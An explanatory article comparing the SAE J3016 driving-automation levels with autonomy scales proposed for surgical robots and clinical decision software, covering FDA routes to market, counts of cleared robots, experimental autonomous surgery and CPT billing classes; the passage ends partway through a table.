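# Autonomy levels for medicine and finance modelled on the SAE driving scale

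## The SAE driving levels and what they grade

An autonomy level is a numbered or named class that shows how a person and a machine divide a task. The best-known levels are for driving. The J3016 standard from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a competent person could. Since 2017, doctors, engineers, regulators and insurers have proposed similar levels for surgical robots, diagnostic software, insulin pumps, anaesthesia machines and financial systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, or a bank that lets software turn down loans, wants a short answer about who is in charge, and a level provides one in a single digit. Can one number show who is in charge when software takes part in a clinical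 or financial decision?

Being in charge means holding authority, which is the power to make a decision take effect or to stop it. Whether a driving scale can grade authority depends on what its levels meant in driving. SAE International defines those levels in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, whose latest edition is from April 2021. SAE wrote it jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes a technically equivalent text. A revision has been under way since August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

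### The job before the machine

SAE uses the psychologist J. A. Michon's division of driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane.

The dynamic driving task is the tactical and operational part of driving, carried out in real time and in traffic. It has six subtasks: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn or gestures. Monitoring and responding together make up object and event detection and response. A driver completes this process by, for example, spotting a stalled lorry, recognising it, getting ready to brake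 and then braking.

Fallback is the response, by a person or the automated system, when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. A person may simply continue driving by hand. An automated system has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A typical example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing.

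The conditions form the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. They can include road type, weather, speed, time of day and lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may drive only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

SAE grades only systems that perform part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. Blind-spot and lane-departure warnings similarly fall outside the taxonomy because they give the driver information but do none of the driving. A great deal of medical software gives doctors information in the same way, and on a strict reading of J3016 it would never rise above Level 0.

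### Six levels in one traffic jam

SAE assigns a level based on whether the system controls steering, speed or both, whether it also detects and responds to objects and events, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether its operating domain has limits.

| Level and name | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
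| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A commuter in dense, slow freeway traffic does all the driving at Level 0, even if the car might brake once in an emergency. At Level 1, adaptive cruise control keeps the gap to the car ahead while she steers. A Level 2 feature controls both the gap and the steering, but she is still the driver. The feature can recognise only some of the things that happen on a road, so she has to watch for the rest and step in without waiting for a prompt. In SAE's example, a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left in stop-and-go traffic. The driver notices and either corrects the steering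 or switches the feature off.

A Level 3 traffic-jam feature performs the entire dynamic driving task for as long as the jam lasts. The commuter becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. She need not supervise, but she must be receptive, which SAE compares to noticing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. If the feature comes upon a crash scene that it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and she takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. If a tyre bursts, she should feel the car pull and take over even if no alert sounds. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore moves the monitoring from the person to the system, although the two cars might look identical from the outside.

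At Level 4, responsibility for the fallback moves from the driver to the system. If a computing module fails, or the jam clears while the commuter is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition. It may still alert her that the jam is over and that she should drive if she wants to get home. SAE does not count this as a request to intervene, because safety no longer depends on her answer. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation on the NewlyPossible website, says that if the car prompts you to drive, you must do so at Level 3 to stay safe and at Level 4 to reach your destination.

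SAE places a feature at Level 4 only if the system can manage the fallback every time. Some features can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder but need the driver when there is none, so they stay at Level 3. Stopping in the lane after the commuter has ignored a request to intervene does not raise the level either. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a vehicle function outside the taxonomy.

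A feature that works only in traffic jams cannot be Level 5, however well it drives, because its operating domain is limited.

The standard's detailed table of roles contains another shift that the short summary leaves out. At Levels 1 to 3, the system hands the car back as soon as the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. SAE has good reasons for allowing this, because a person who suddenly takes the wheel in a high-speed convoy with tiny gaps may cause the crash the system was avoiding. Designers may even bar passengers from performing the fallback. Anyone who cares about the power to stop a decision will probably find this the most important change on the scale, yet it is not among the criteria that determine the level.

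### The disclaimers that borrowers often drop

J3016 includes a long list of warnings about its use. People who copy the table into another field can easily leave out the warnings, several of which directly concern authority.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level, which expresses design intent and is not a measurement. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify it. A user who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is therefore still the fallback-ready user, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 even if a safety driver supervises it the whole time. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a level together with an operating domain as a promise that the developer makes to the public, which seems the right word because a promise can be broken. In a hospital, a level of this sort would describe what the maker expects a doctor to do, but it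 would not be evidence that any doctor does it.

Then there is the matter of rank. Level assignments are "nominal, rather than ordinal". A nominal scale is a set of classes with no order among them, as with blood groups; an ordinal scale ranks its classes from less to more, with no fixed distance between them. SAE denies that a higher number means a better system, a more sophisticated one or one that reaches the market later, and it forbids fractions such as 2.5. Its best evidence is the airport shuttle. Driverless people movers have run for decades on fixed courses behind barriers, and they count as Level 4. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. Still, the table above does look like a ladder, and SAE itself writes of a "step-wise progression" through the levels, so readers who rank them have some excuse. (*A Taxonomic Odyssey*,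 a Delft study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme, *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, also notes concerns about its clarity.)

The scale also combines two separate axes, what a system does and the conditions under which it does it. SAE acknowledges that it collapses them "for simplicity". Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works at any speed or only at high speed. An accurate description of a feature between Levels 1 and 4 therefore has to give the operating domain as well as the level, a pair that SAE calls a usage specification. Combining the axes also means that the steps between levels differ in kind. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 shifts a role from the human to the system, while moving from Level 4 to Level 5 only expands the operating domain.

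An SAE level also applies to a feature rather than to the whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so its level at any moment depends on which of them the driver has switched on.

J3016 defines the roles of the user and the system in technical terms, not legal ones. Whether a system meets a level does not determine whether it is safe or compliant. SAE discourages the word "control" because it has too many meanings in law and engineering, and because saying that the driver lacks control might wrongly suggest "the loss of all human authority". Other fields have nonetheless based their charts of who is in charge on J3016.

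SAE adapted its levels from work on a legal question by a project group at the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues set out five degrees in a table dated September 2010: driver only, assisted, partial, high and full automation. They described each degree by what the driver still had to do. Under partial automation, the driver must monitor the system at all times. Under high automation, the driver may look away but must take over after a warning that leaves enough time to do so. Under full automation, the system stops the car safely if the driver never responds.

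German traffic law at the time required a driver's permanent attention, so BASt found that partial automation complied with the law but high and full automation did not. The line between today's Levels 2 and 3 follows that legal boundary. SAE kept most of the scheme, added a sixth level at the top and changed the names, so that BASt's "high" corresponds to SAE's "conditional" and BASt's "full" to SAE's "high". Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport now presents a simplified BASt classification for ordinary users with three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous.

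SAE rejects the term "autonomous". By SAE's account, roboticists long used it for systems with the ability and authority to decide independently, but casual usage then stretched it to cover almost any automation. A car that relies on outside communication for important functions would be better called cooperative. In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving system follows its user's commands. Medicine still uses the word, but in a narrower sense, for a system that reaches a clinical conclusion or acts without a professional's interpretation at that moment. A system is assistive if a professional must interpret its output before it has any effect.

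The SAE levels do not grade strategic decisions, which is probably their most important omission for other fields. The dynamic driving task excludes deciding whether to travel and where to go, so even a Level 5 car goes where someone sends it. SAE allows that a ride-hailing fleet may automate timing, routes and even destinations, but only to serve purposes that a human dispatcher or a dispatching company has defined, and this automation does not raise the level. The nearest equivalents in a hospital or a bank are decisions about whether to operate, treat or lend. These are the decisions where people most want to know who has authority, and a faithful copy of the driving scale would leave them out.

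### Five questions for other fields

"Who is in charge?" bundles together several questions that a comparison across fields has to keep apart. There are five of them.

The SAE driving levels barely cover who proposes an action, because a warning or a suggestion does not count as driving. In medicine and finance, a proposal may be all the software produces, such as a suggested dose or a recommended trade.

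A proposal becomes a decision when a person or system accepts, changes or refuses it. Different parties can make different decisions in the same trip. At Level 3, the driving system takes over the choice of manoeuvre, while the user still chooses the destination.

One question is who carries out an action. In a car, carrying out an action means steering, braking or accelerating. In other fields, it may mean cutting tissue, releasing a drug or moving money. Whoever carries out an action may have had no part in choosing it.

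The watcher is the person or system placed to notice an error while there is still time to act. As in SAE's fire alarm example, a nurse who comes when an alarm sounds is doing a different job from one who sits and watches the patient.

A plan for failure must name who takes over and define a safe state to aim for. Gasser and colleagues observe that a stationary car is relatively safe by the laws of physics, though this depends on its surroundings. Halfway through an operation, there is no equivalent safe place to stop, and stopping the machine may be the most dangerous option.

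For the manoeuvres of the Level 3 traffic-jam feature, the answer to the first four questions is "the system", and the answer to the fifth is "the commuter". One digit can represent that pattern because driving roles pass from driver to system in a fixed order, starting with steering and speed, then monitoring, then the fallback. Roles in other fields need not follow that order. A program might choose a treatment that only a person can give, or a robot might carry out a surgeon's plan with great precision but have no part in making it. If both kinds of system exist, it is hard to see which should get the higher number.

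### Three US routes to market

Many of the systems people have tried to grade are medical devices, and their makers generally have to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them in the United States. The maker states the device's intended use, meaning its purpose and the users and patients it is meant for. The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I, II or III, with Class III the highest, and offers three main routes to market.

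In a 510(k), the maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, called the predicate. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* calls such a device "substantially equivalent". Most moderate-risk devices go through this process, according to *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023), a briefing from the US National Institutes of Health.

De Novo is for a new type of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA judges the device on its own merits and, if it grants the request, places it in Class I or II. Other makers can then use it as a predicate for their own 510(k)s, as FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains.

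Most Class III devices go through premarket approval, or PMA. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes it as the most stringent type of application and says it requires enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If a new device's De Novo request fails, the device stays in Class III, and its maker generally has to apply for premarket approval or return with better data.

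## Levels for surgical robots

The best-known scale for surgical robots comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), a two-page editorial that grew out of a meeting in Washington the year before. Its twelve authors were mostly engineers and doctors. The editorial noted that cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none, and it proposed six levels for medical robots. It offered them as "one possible framework" for discussion, but people now cite them less tentatively.

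### From remote control to robotic surgeon

At Level 0, no autonomy, the robot only follows the user's commands. Yang and colleagues include remote-controlled robots here, even those that scale down the surgeon's hand movements, because the robot still makes the movement the surgeon intended. At Level 1, robot assistance, the robot gives some mechanical guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control. An example is a virtual fixture, a software boundary that keeps an instrument inside a permitted region. At Level 2, task autonomy, the surgeon's control becomes discrete. For example, she marks where a row of stitches should go, then watches the robot sew it and intervenes if needed.

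At Level 3 (conditional autonomy), the robot devises strategies for a task, and a human either picks one or approves the robot's choice. The robot can then do the task without close oversight. The 2017 paper's example is a powered artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move and adjusts by itself, but this doesn't fit the definition well because the wearer never approves a strategy. A Level 4 robot (high autonomy) makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, like a trainee surgeon operating while a senior one watches. A Level 5 robot (full autonomy) needs no human. It can perform an entire operation and, on a broad reading, every procedure that a general surgeon performs. The paper classed such a robot as science fiction but considered some existing medical devices to be at Level 3 already.

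Several of the level names come from J3016, but the levels are divided differently. Level 3 begins in driving when the system takes over watching the road, and in surgery when the robot devises a plan and the surgeon approves it. Approving a plan is closer to choosing a route, which SAE did not grade, than to watching the road. In this respect, the surgical scale is a better guide to who has authority.

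Level 4 differs even more from its meaning in driving. A Level 4 car handles its own failures while the passenger sleeps, but a Level 4 surgical robot has a doctor supervising it, which in a car would suggest Level 2. Supervision also doesn't decline steadily as the levels rise. The surgeon monitors the robot at Level 2, need not watch closely at Level 3, and supervises again at Level 4. The robot makes bigger decisions at Level 4 than at Level 3. The surgical definitions don't use fallback, which separates Levels 3 and 4 in driving.

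Level 5 both removes the supervisor and widens the range of procedures. A robot that could remove an appendix unsupervised but do nothing else couldn't be Level 4, which requires a supervisor, and on the broad reading of Level 5, one procedure isn't enough. Under J3016, it would be a Level 4 system with a narrow operating domain.

### When a device would be practising medicine

Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at Level 5, "and possibly Level 4", would be practising medicine as well as being a medical device. The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, which they say is left to the medical societies. The agency can check whether a robot cuts where its plan says it should, but a doctor decides whether the patient needs the cut, and a robot that made that decision would fall partly outside the agency's remit. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA certify that the robot's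 design is safe, and that the medical profession license the robotic surgeon as it licenses human ones.

Up to Level 3, a surgical robot counts as a device because a surgeon approves what it does. A Level 3 robot may devise the whole plan, but the decision still counts as the surgeon's. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) observe that the Level 2 and 3 robots on the US market all limit risk by having a surgeon review and decide what the robot will do. They doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. The safeguard already has a weakness at Level 3, because a surgeon can approve a plan out of habit and still satisfy the definition.

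A maker that could build a more independent robot probably also has a commercial reason to keep the surgeon's approval step. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of device makers in which bringing a 510(k) device to market cost about $31 million on average, against $94 million for one that needed premarket approval. The 510(k) devices took 10 months from first filing to clearance, and the others took 54 months from first contact with the agency to market. These periods start at different points, so the real gap is probably smaller. Lee and colleagues report speculation that the FDA would require premarket approval for Level 4 and 5 robots, and they worry about how that would affect small companies.

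### Four functions in place of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in the same year. As Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explain in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 describes a medical system's degree of autonomy through four functions that someone or something has to perform: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. These correspond to the first four of the five questions about any system, namely who proposes, chooses, carries out and watches. No separate function covers the fifth question, who takes over on failure.

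If each of the four functions belongs wholly to the person or wholly to the machine, there are 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, and a six-level scale can represent only six of them. Nagy and Haidegger use a scale that deliberately simplifies the IEC's scheme into six levels. The level names are much like Yang's, except that Level 3 becomes "supervised autonomy". From that level up, they expect the robot to notice unexpected events and either deal with them or hand control back. This requirement is close to J3016's Level 3 and is missing from Yang's.

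They also add two more five-point scales to recover some of the lost detail. One grades the environment, from a training toy to a living body with all its natural motion, and the other grades the task, from moving pegs to stopping acute bleeding. Together, the two scales partly serve as an operating domain.

Lee and colleagues based their Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) on Yang's levels, the IEC and ISO standards, and comments from surgeons. Their definitions keep the IEC's four verbs, so the levels can be laid out by function.

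| LASR level | Generates the plan | Selects it | Executes it | Monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, if the surgeon approves | Robot | Robot |
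| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

A surgeon may supervise at any level, so "robot" in the last column doesn't mean that nobody else is watching.

LASR moved the boundary between Yang and colleagues' Levels 3 and 4. For Yang and colleagues, a robot that picks a single plan and asks the surgeon to approve it is at Level 3. In LASR, a robot that picks the best plan and seeks approval is at Level 4, while at Level 3 it proposes strategies and the surgeon chooses or revises them. LASR's Level 4 also allows the robot to ask the surgeon to step in when it is too uncertain to guarantee safety, yet requires it to be able to finish the operation even if she doesn't. These provisions fit together awkwardly, because a robot that is too uncertain to be safe should presumably not carry on.

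### Forty-nine robots on the US market

Lee and colleagues used LASR to count the surgical robots that the FDA had authorised. They searched the agency's 510(k) and De Novo databases for decisions from January 2015 onwards, along with its register of device identifiers, and ran the last search on 11 December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. The team then reviewed 6,445 full reports and grouped 1,620 of them into 49 distinct robots, counting all generations of a robot as one.

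Of the 49 surgical robots, 42 were at Level 1, 4 at Level 2, 3 at Level 3 and none higher. Forty-four came through the FDA's 510(k) route and five through De Novo.

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data with their submissions: 13 of the 42 at Level 1, three of the four at Level 2 and all three at Level 3. The more autonomous robots were more likely to have these data, but seven robots are too few to establish a rule. For the other 30 robots, surgeons and patients had to rely on whatever evidence appeared elsewhere.

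The paper reports a trend towards greater autonomy, and its dates give this modest support. Of the 34 robots new since 2015, 30 were at Level 1. The three robots at Level 3 are a bone-milling robot for hip and knee surgery (TSolution One), a prostate biopsy robot (iSR'obot Mona Lisa) and a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants (ARTAS iX). The FDA first cleared the biopsy and hair robots in 2011 and the bone-milling robot in 2015. No newer robot reached Level 3 in the next eight years.

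LASR grades a robot by its most autonomous capability, which can overstate how autonomous the robot is overall. Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery in the abdomen, is at Level 2. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) cites its software for moving the camera by tracking the surgeon's eyes, but notes that autonomy is only a limited part of what such robots do. SAE avoids this problem in cars by grading each feature separately.

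Lee and colleagues write that the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to stress that a surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. But by their definitions, this was not true of seven cleared robots.

Khanna and colleagues still used these totals in 2025, but the FDA has cleared more robots since the totals were compiled. It authorized CMR Surgical's Versius through the De Novo pathway in October 2024 and later gave its successor, Versius Plus, a 510(k) clearance for gallbladder removal, according to Medical Design & Development's *CMR Surgical's Robot Earns FDA Clearance*. It had also cleared Medtronic's Hugo for urology by early December 2025, according to Alleyne's (2025) *Medtronic’s ‘Hugo’ Surgical Robot Receives FDA Clearance*. Revolve Surgical's table-mounted arm works under the surgeon's direct control, according to MassRobotics'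 *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical robot*, which would make it Level 1.

The clearance for Moon Surgical's Maestro includes a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, for changing its AI software, ScoPilot, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*. An autonomy level assigned from the original clearance papers may therefore describe software that has since changed.

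*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still places surgical robots almost entirely at Level 1, with a surgeon steering them in real time.

### One robot, several levels

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, instead puts most commercial systems at Level 0. The two papers use different definitions of Level 0 but don't disagree about what the robots do. Yang and colleagues put a remote-controlled robot at Level 0 because it adds nothing to the surgeon's commands, whereas LASR keeps Level 0 for operations without a robot, so the same machine starts at Level 1.

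Classifications of bone-milling robots differ. Before a joint replacement, TSolution One's planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy. The robot then cuts the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Lee and colleagues call this Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put active bone-milling robots at Level 4. In their account, the surgeon validates a plan and registers the anatomy (matches the plan to the patient's actual bone), and the robot removes bone under supervision.

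Both groups would describe the roles in nearly the same way: the surgeon chooses the plan and watches the robot execute it. They differ over which role sets the level. Lee and colleagues place the robot at Level 3 because the surgeon still selects or revises the strategy. Gumbs and colleagues emphasise that "it is the machine and not the hand" that alters the tissue, and they count that as a Level 4 action even though someone programmed every movement beforehand.

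Lee and colleagues' Level 3 rating fits Yang's group's original scale better than Level 4 does. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions, and a robot that mills bone according to a validated plan makes none. But Level 3 isn't a perfect fit either, because LASR requires a Level 3 robot to keep monitoring the operation and update its strategies, and the short entry for TSolution One mentions a tailored plan and automatic cutting but no updating. Without the software's part in the planning, the robot would be executing a preset task, which is Level 2.

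The two schemes would differ more on laser eye surgery. Gumbs and colleagues also place it at Level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. LASR describes a robot that depends on the surgeon for its parameters as Level 2, so the laser would be two levels lower under LASR, even though the steps of the procedure are undisputed.

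Researchers using the same scale, LASR, can still rate the same robot differently. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled water jet after the surgeon has marked the contours, angle and depth. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2. Khanna and colleagues cite Lee's count but give AquaBeam as their example of Level 3, because the robot carries out a patient-specific plan without the surgeon's direct control at that moment. Lee's group gives more weight to where the plan came from, and Khanna's to who is moving the instrument.

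The most extreme case is the cardiac pacemaker, which Gumbs and colleagues call Level 5 "in all but name". It senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. But it performs one narrow task, while Yang's Level 5 was a robotic surgeon that could perform an entire operation, so a hospital would learn very little about either from the level number alone.

### What experimental robots have done

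Research robots are much more autonomous than the products on sale. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) traces autonomy in surgery back to PROBOT, a prostate robot from 1991. Autonomy on soft tissue took much longer, because the tissue stretches and moves when an instrument touches it. In 2016 McKinley and colleagues had a robot find and remove rubber tumours from silicone pads. The 2026 paper counts only three previous studies in which an autonomous robot removed a complete tumour mass.

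The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together the ends of tubular organs. Khanna and colleagues rate it Level 3 and say its results in live pigs were comparable to those of manual keyhole surgery. STAR fits the definition of Level 3 about as closely as any robot does, because it tracks near-infrared markers on the tissue and plans the stitches, while the surgeon can choose between plans, modify them and start the one she wants.

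The Johns Hopkins gallbladder work attracted more attention. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a learned system on the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal. The system controlled a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally steers from a console. It completed the stage without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested, which were outside the body and new to the system. The stage has 17 steps, including return movements. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct that carries bile and cuts between them, then does the same to the artery.

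SRT-H consists of two models. Every three seconds, the upper model takes the five latest camera frames and outputs the next step in words, whether a correction is needed and, if so, a corrective instruction such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower model turns one of these instructions into about two seconds of motion. For part of the training, the team deliberately started the instruments in bad positions and a person demonstrated how to recover. In one test video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once and the upper model redirects it to one.

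Recovery of this kind matters a great deal in long procedures. A robot that got each of 17 steps right 99% of the time but could not correct its mistakes would finish the sequence only about 84% of the time.

The phrase "without human intervention" needs qualifying, because the robot paused for people to load clips and swap tools, which a surgical nurse would ordinarily do (*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI). People had probably also prepared the organs before the robot started. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers made the training recordings, some 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. They first dissected the tissue by hand until the duct and artery were clearly visible, and they excluded about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal, with crossing or branching vessels. If the eight test organs were prepared similarly,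 a person had already done much of the work of identifying the anatomy before the robot began.

Axel Krieger, one of the Johns Hopkins engineers, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the system learned by watching experts. But Hansen and colleagues report that the demonstrators were two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident, which arguably makes the result more impressive.

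The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, which is a strong start, but the sample is small. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still succeed in all eight about once in every 17 sets of eight. In a preliminary comparison with one surgeon, the robot was nearly 41% slower, though Krieger explained that the team ran it slowly so that they could step in.

It's hard to give SRT-H a level. The robot chose each next step itself, and no surgeon approved a plan for the particular patient, which sounds like Level 4 or above. But it chose from a short, fixed sequence within one stage of one operation, and Krieger insists that a surgeon would always supervise and could always take over. Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy", which describes the robot well but doesn't match any level on the scale.

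*SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for robotic stitching, describes SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing. Nelson and colleagues assembled 780 hours of medical robot recordings from more than 50 institutions and trained a model, GR00T-H, on them. GR00T-H completed a suturing benchmark from start to finish in 25% of trials, while the other models they tested did not complete it in any.

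*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) tested a learned system for appendix removal on four anaesthetised rabbits, once in each, on a single day in September 2026. The system used a powered electrosurgical instrument, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current. The surgeon positioned the instruments, checked that the starting position resembled the training examples, told the system by keypress which phase the operation was in, and could take control at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, a safety program stopped the arm because of a bad joint position before the learned system had acted.

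This robot worked in a much harder environment than SRT-H but made fewer decisions, since the surgeon chose the phase. A single level would hide both differences. The case of the fourth rabbit also shows that the fallback has two parts, a program that stops the arm and a surgeon who then has to deal with the animal.

Humanoid surgical robots can be less autonomous than they look. In July 2026, surgeons at UC San Diego used them to remove gallbladders from two live pigs. The surgeons controlled the robots remotely, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*, so the robots are at Level 0 or 1. The robots had no compatible clip applier, and according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), the team clipped the duct by ordinary keyhole surgery. SRT-H had performed that stage on its own a year earlier, on dead tissue.

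Full autonomy may not be the most useful goal. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026; a different Yang) see little need to automate a whole procedure. Their example is removing a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. Steering through the blood vessels is the hardest part, so they would automate that first and leave the initial entry into an artery to local staff, who can learn it with modest training. The robot would propose a plan for each subtask, a clinician would approve it, and the robot would carry it out under close supervision, pausing if it detected a fault. Staff in the room would also need to know when and how to step in.

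## Levels for diagnostic and decision software

A surgical robot is like a car in that people can watch it move. Most diagnostic software takes in a scan, a heart tracing or a set of blood results, produces a finding, and is then finished with that patient. The driving scale fits such software badly. Driving continues for as long as the car is in traffic, so it makes sense to ask who is watching and who will take over. A program that reads a single chest X-ray has no continuing task to hand over. If it misses a tumour, it can't issue a request to intervene, because its output is the same as it would be for a healthy lung.

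A person also usually carries out the treatment. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* that a driving system has to steer and brake, but a clinical system need not control the treatment itself. They propose their own scale, from 0 to 4, for AI that sets drug doses. A system is at Level 2 if doctors continually check its choices, whether the machine or a person gives the dose. At Level 3, the final decision passes from the human to the AI, and nobody has to watch continuously, but a human backup remains.

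Some medical software does have a continuing task. Festor and colleagues developed the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. This task seems closer to driving than reading an X-ray does, but it is much harder to supervise. Doctors disagree about the right treatment, so there is no agreed answer to check the recommendations against. A dose can also raise blood pressure immediately, harm the kidneys hours or days later and affect survival weeks later. A doctor watching the AI Clinician may therefore not see a mistake in time to correct it, as a driver can when the car drifts out of its lane.

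### Bitterman's five levels

In 2020 Bitterman, Aerts and Mak published a scale for medical AI in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They kept the existing division between assistive and autonomous software and graded the software within it by who is responsible for monitoring and responding to medical events, who is available as a backup decision-maker, and how narrow the medical domain is. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a Harvard summary of the work, calls the scale a "risk-based model" for regulation and clinical evaluation.

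The two assistive levels leave the decision with the clinician. At Level 1, data presentation, the software displays or highlights information for the clinician to interpret. At Level 2, clinical decision support, it offers an assessment or a recommendation.

The autonomous levels begin at Level 3, conditional automation, where the software is responsible for the response and a clinician stands by as backup. At Level 4, high automation, the software needs no backup clinician, but it works only in a limited domain, such as one disease in one group of patients. At Level 5, full automation, it can work in any medical setting.

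The upper half of this scale follows J3016 closely. In the lower half, Bitterman and colleagues give two levels to software that only informs or advises, all of which would be Level 0 under J3016. A program that highlights a shadow on a scan can therefore have a different level from one that recommends a biopsy.

They also count the health system and the population as part of a domain, along with the disease, because software that works well in one hospital may fail in another with different patients or equipment. They would require a new clinical evaluation for each new domain and population, so they consider Level 5 unlikely in the near term. They think even Level 1 software should go through a closely supervised pilot, because laboratory tests can't show how busy staff will use it.

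The backup also needs practice. Bitterman and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they no longer use, and they suggest simulated system failures as training. Level 3 therefore depends on the clinician's skill as well as the software. A doctor on call may not be a competent backup if she has stopped doing the task herself. Bitterman and colleagues also proposed that liability should vary with the level.

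*Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on diagnostic software, uses the same division and defines assistive tools as those that involve a human "to some degree" in analysis and decisions. This definition covers both a doctor who spends ten minutes checking a result and one who accepts it without looking.

### A scale for billing codes

The scale with the most direct effect on American medicine comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). US doctors use CPT codes to report their services, and insurers use them to track and pay for those services. Appendix S of CPT sorts AI services into three classes, and applicants for new codes use it to choose their wording.

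Appendix S took effect in January 2022. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that CPT codes traditionally describe a doctor's work, whose value depends on time, skill, mental effort and the stress of a possible mistake. The working group that drafted Appendix S wanted to describe the machine's work in relation to the doctor's, so that payment could reflect what each contributed. AI doesn't always reduce the doctor's share of the work, and complicated output may increase it.

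This table shows the original definitions, as printed in the American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), beside the revised ones in its *CPT Appendix S*. "Doctor" here includes other qualified health professionals.

| Class or level | As introduced | As revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or category, and without interpreting it |
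| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to give clinically meaningful output | Gives a number or category that differs in kind from the input and contributes to patient care, but doesn't interpret it |
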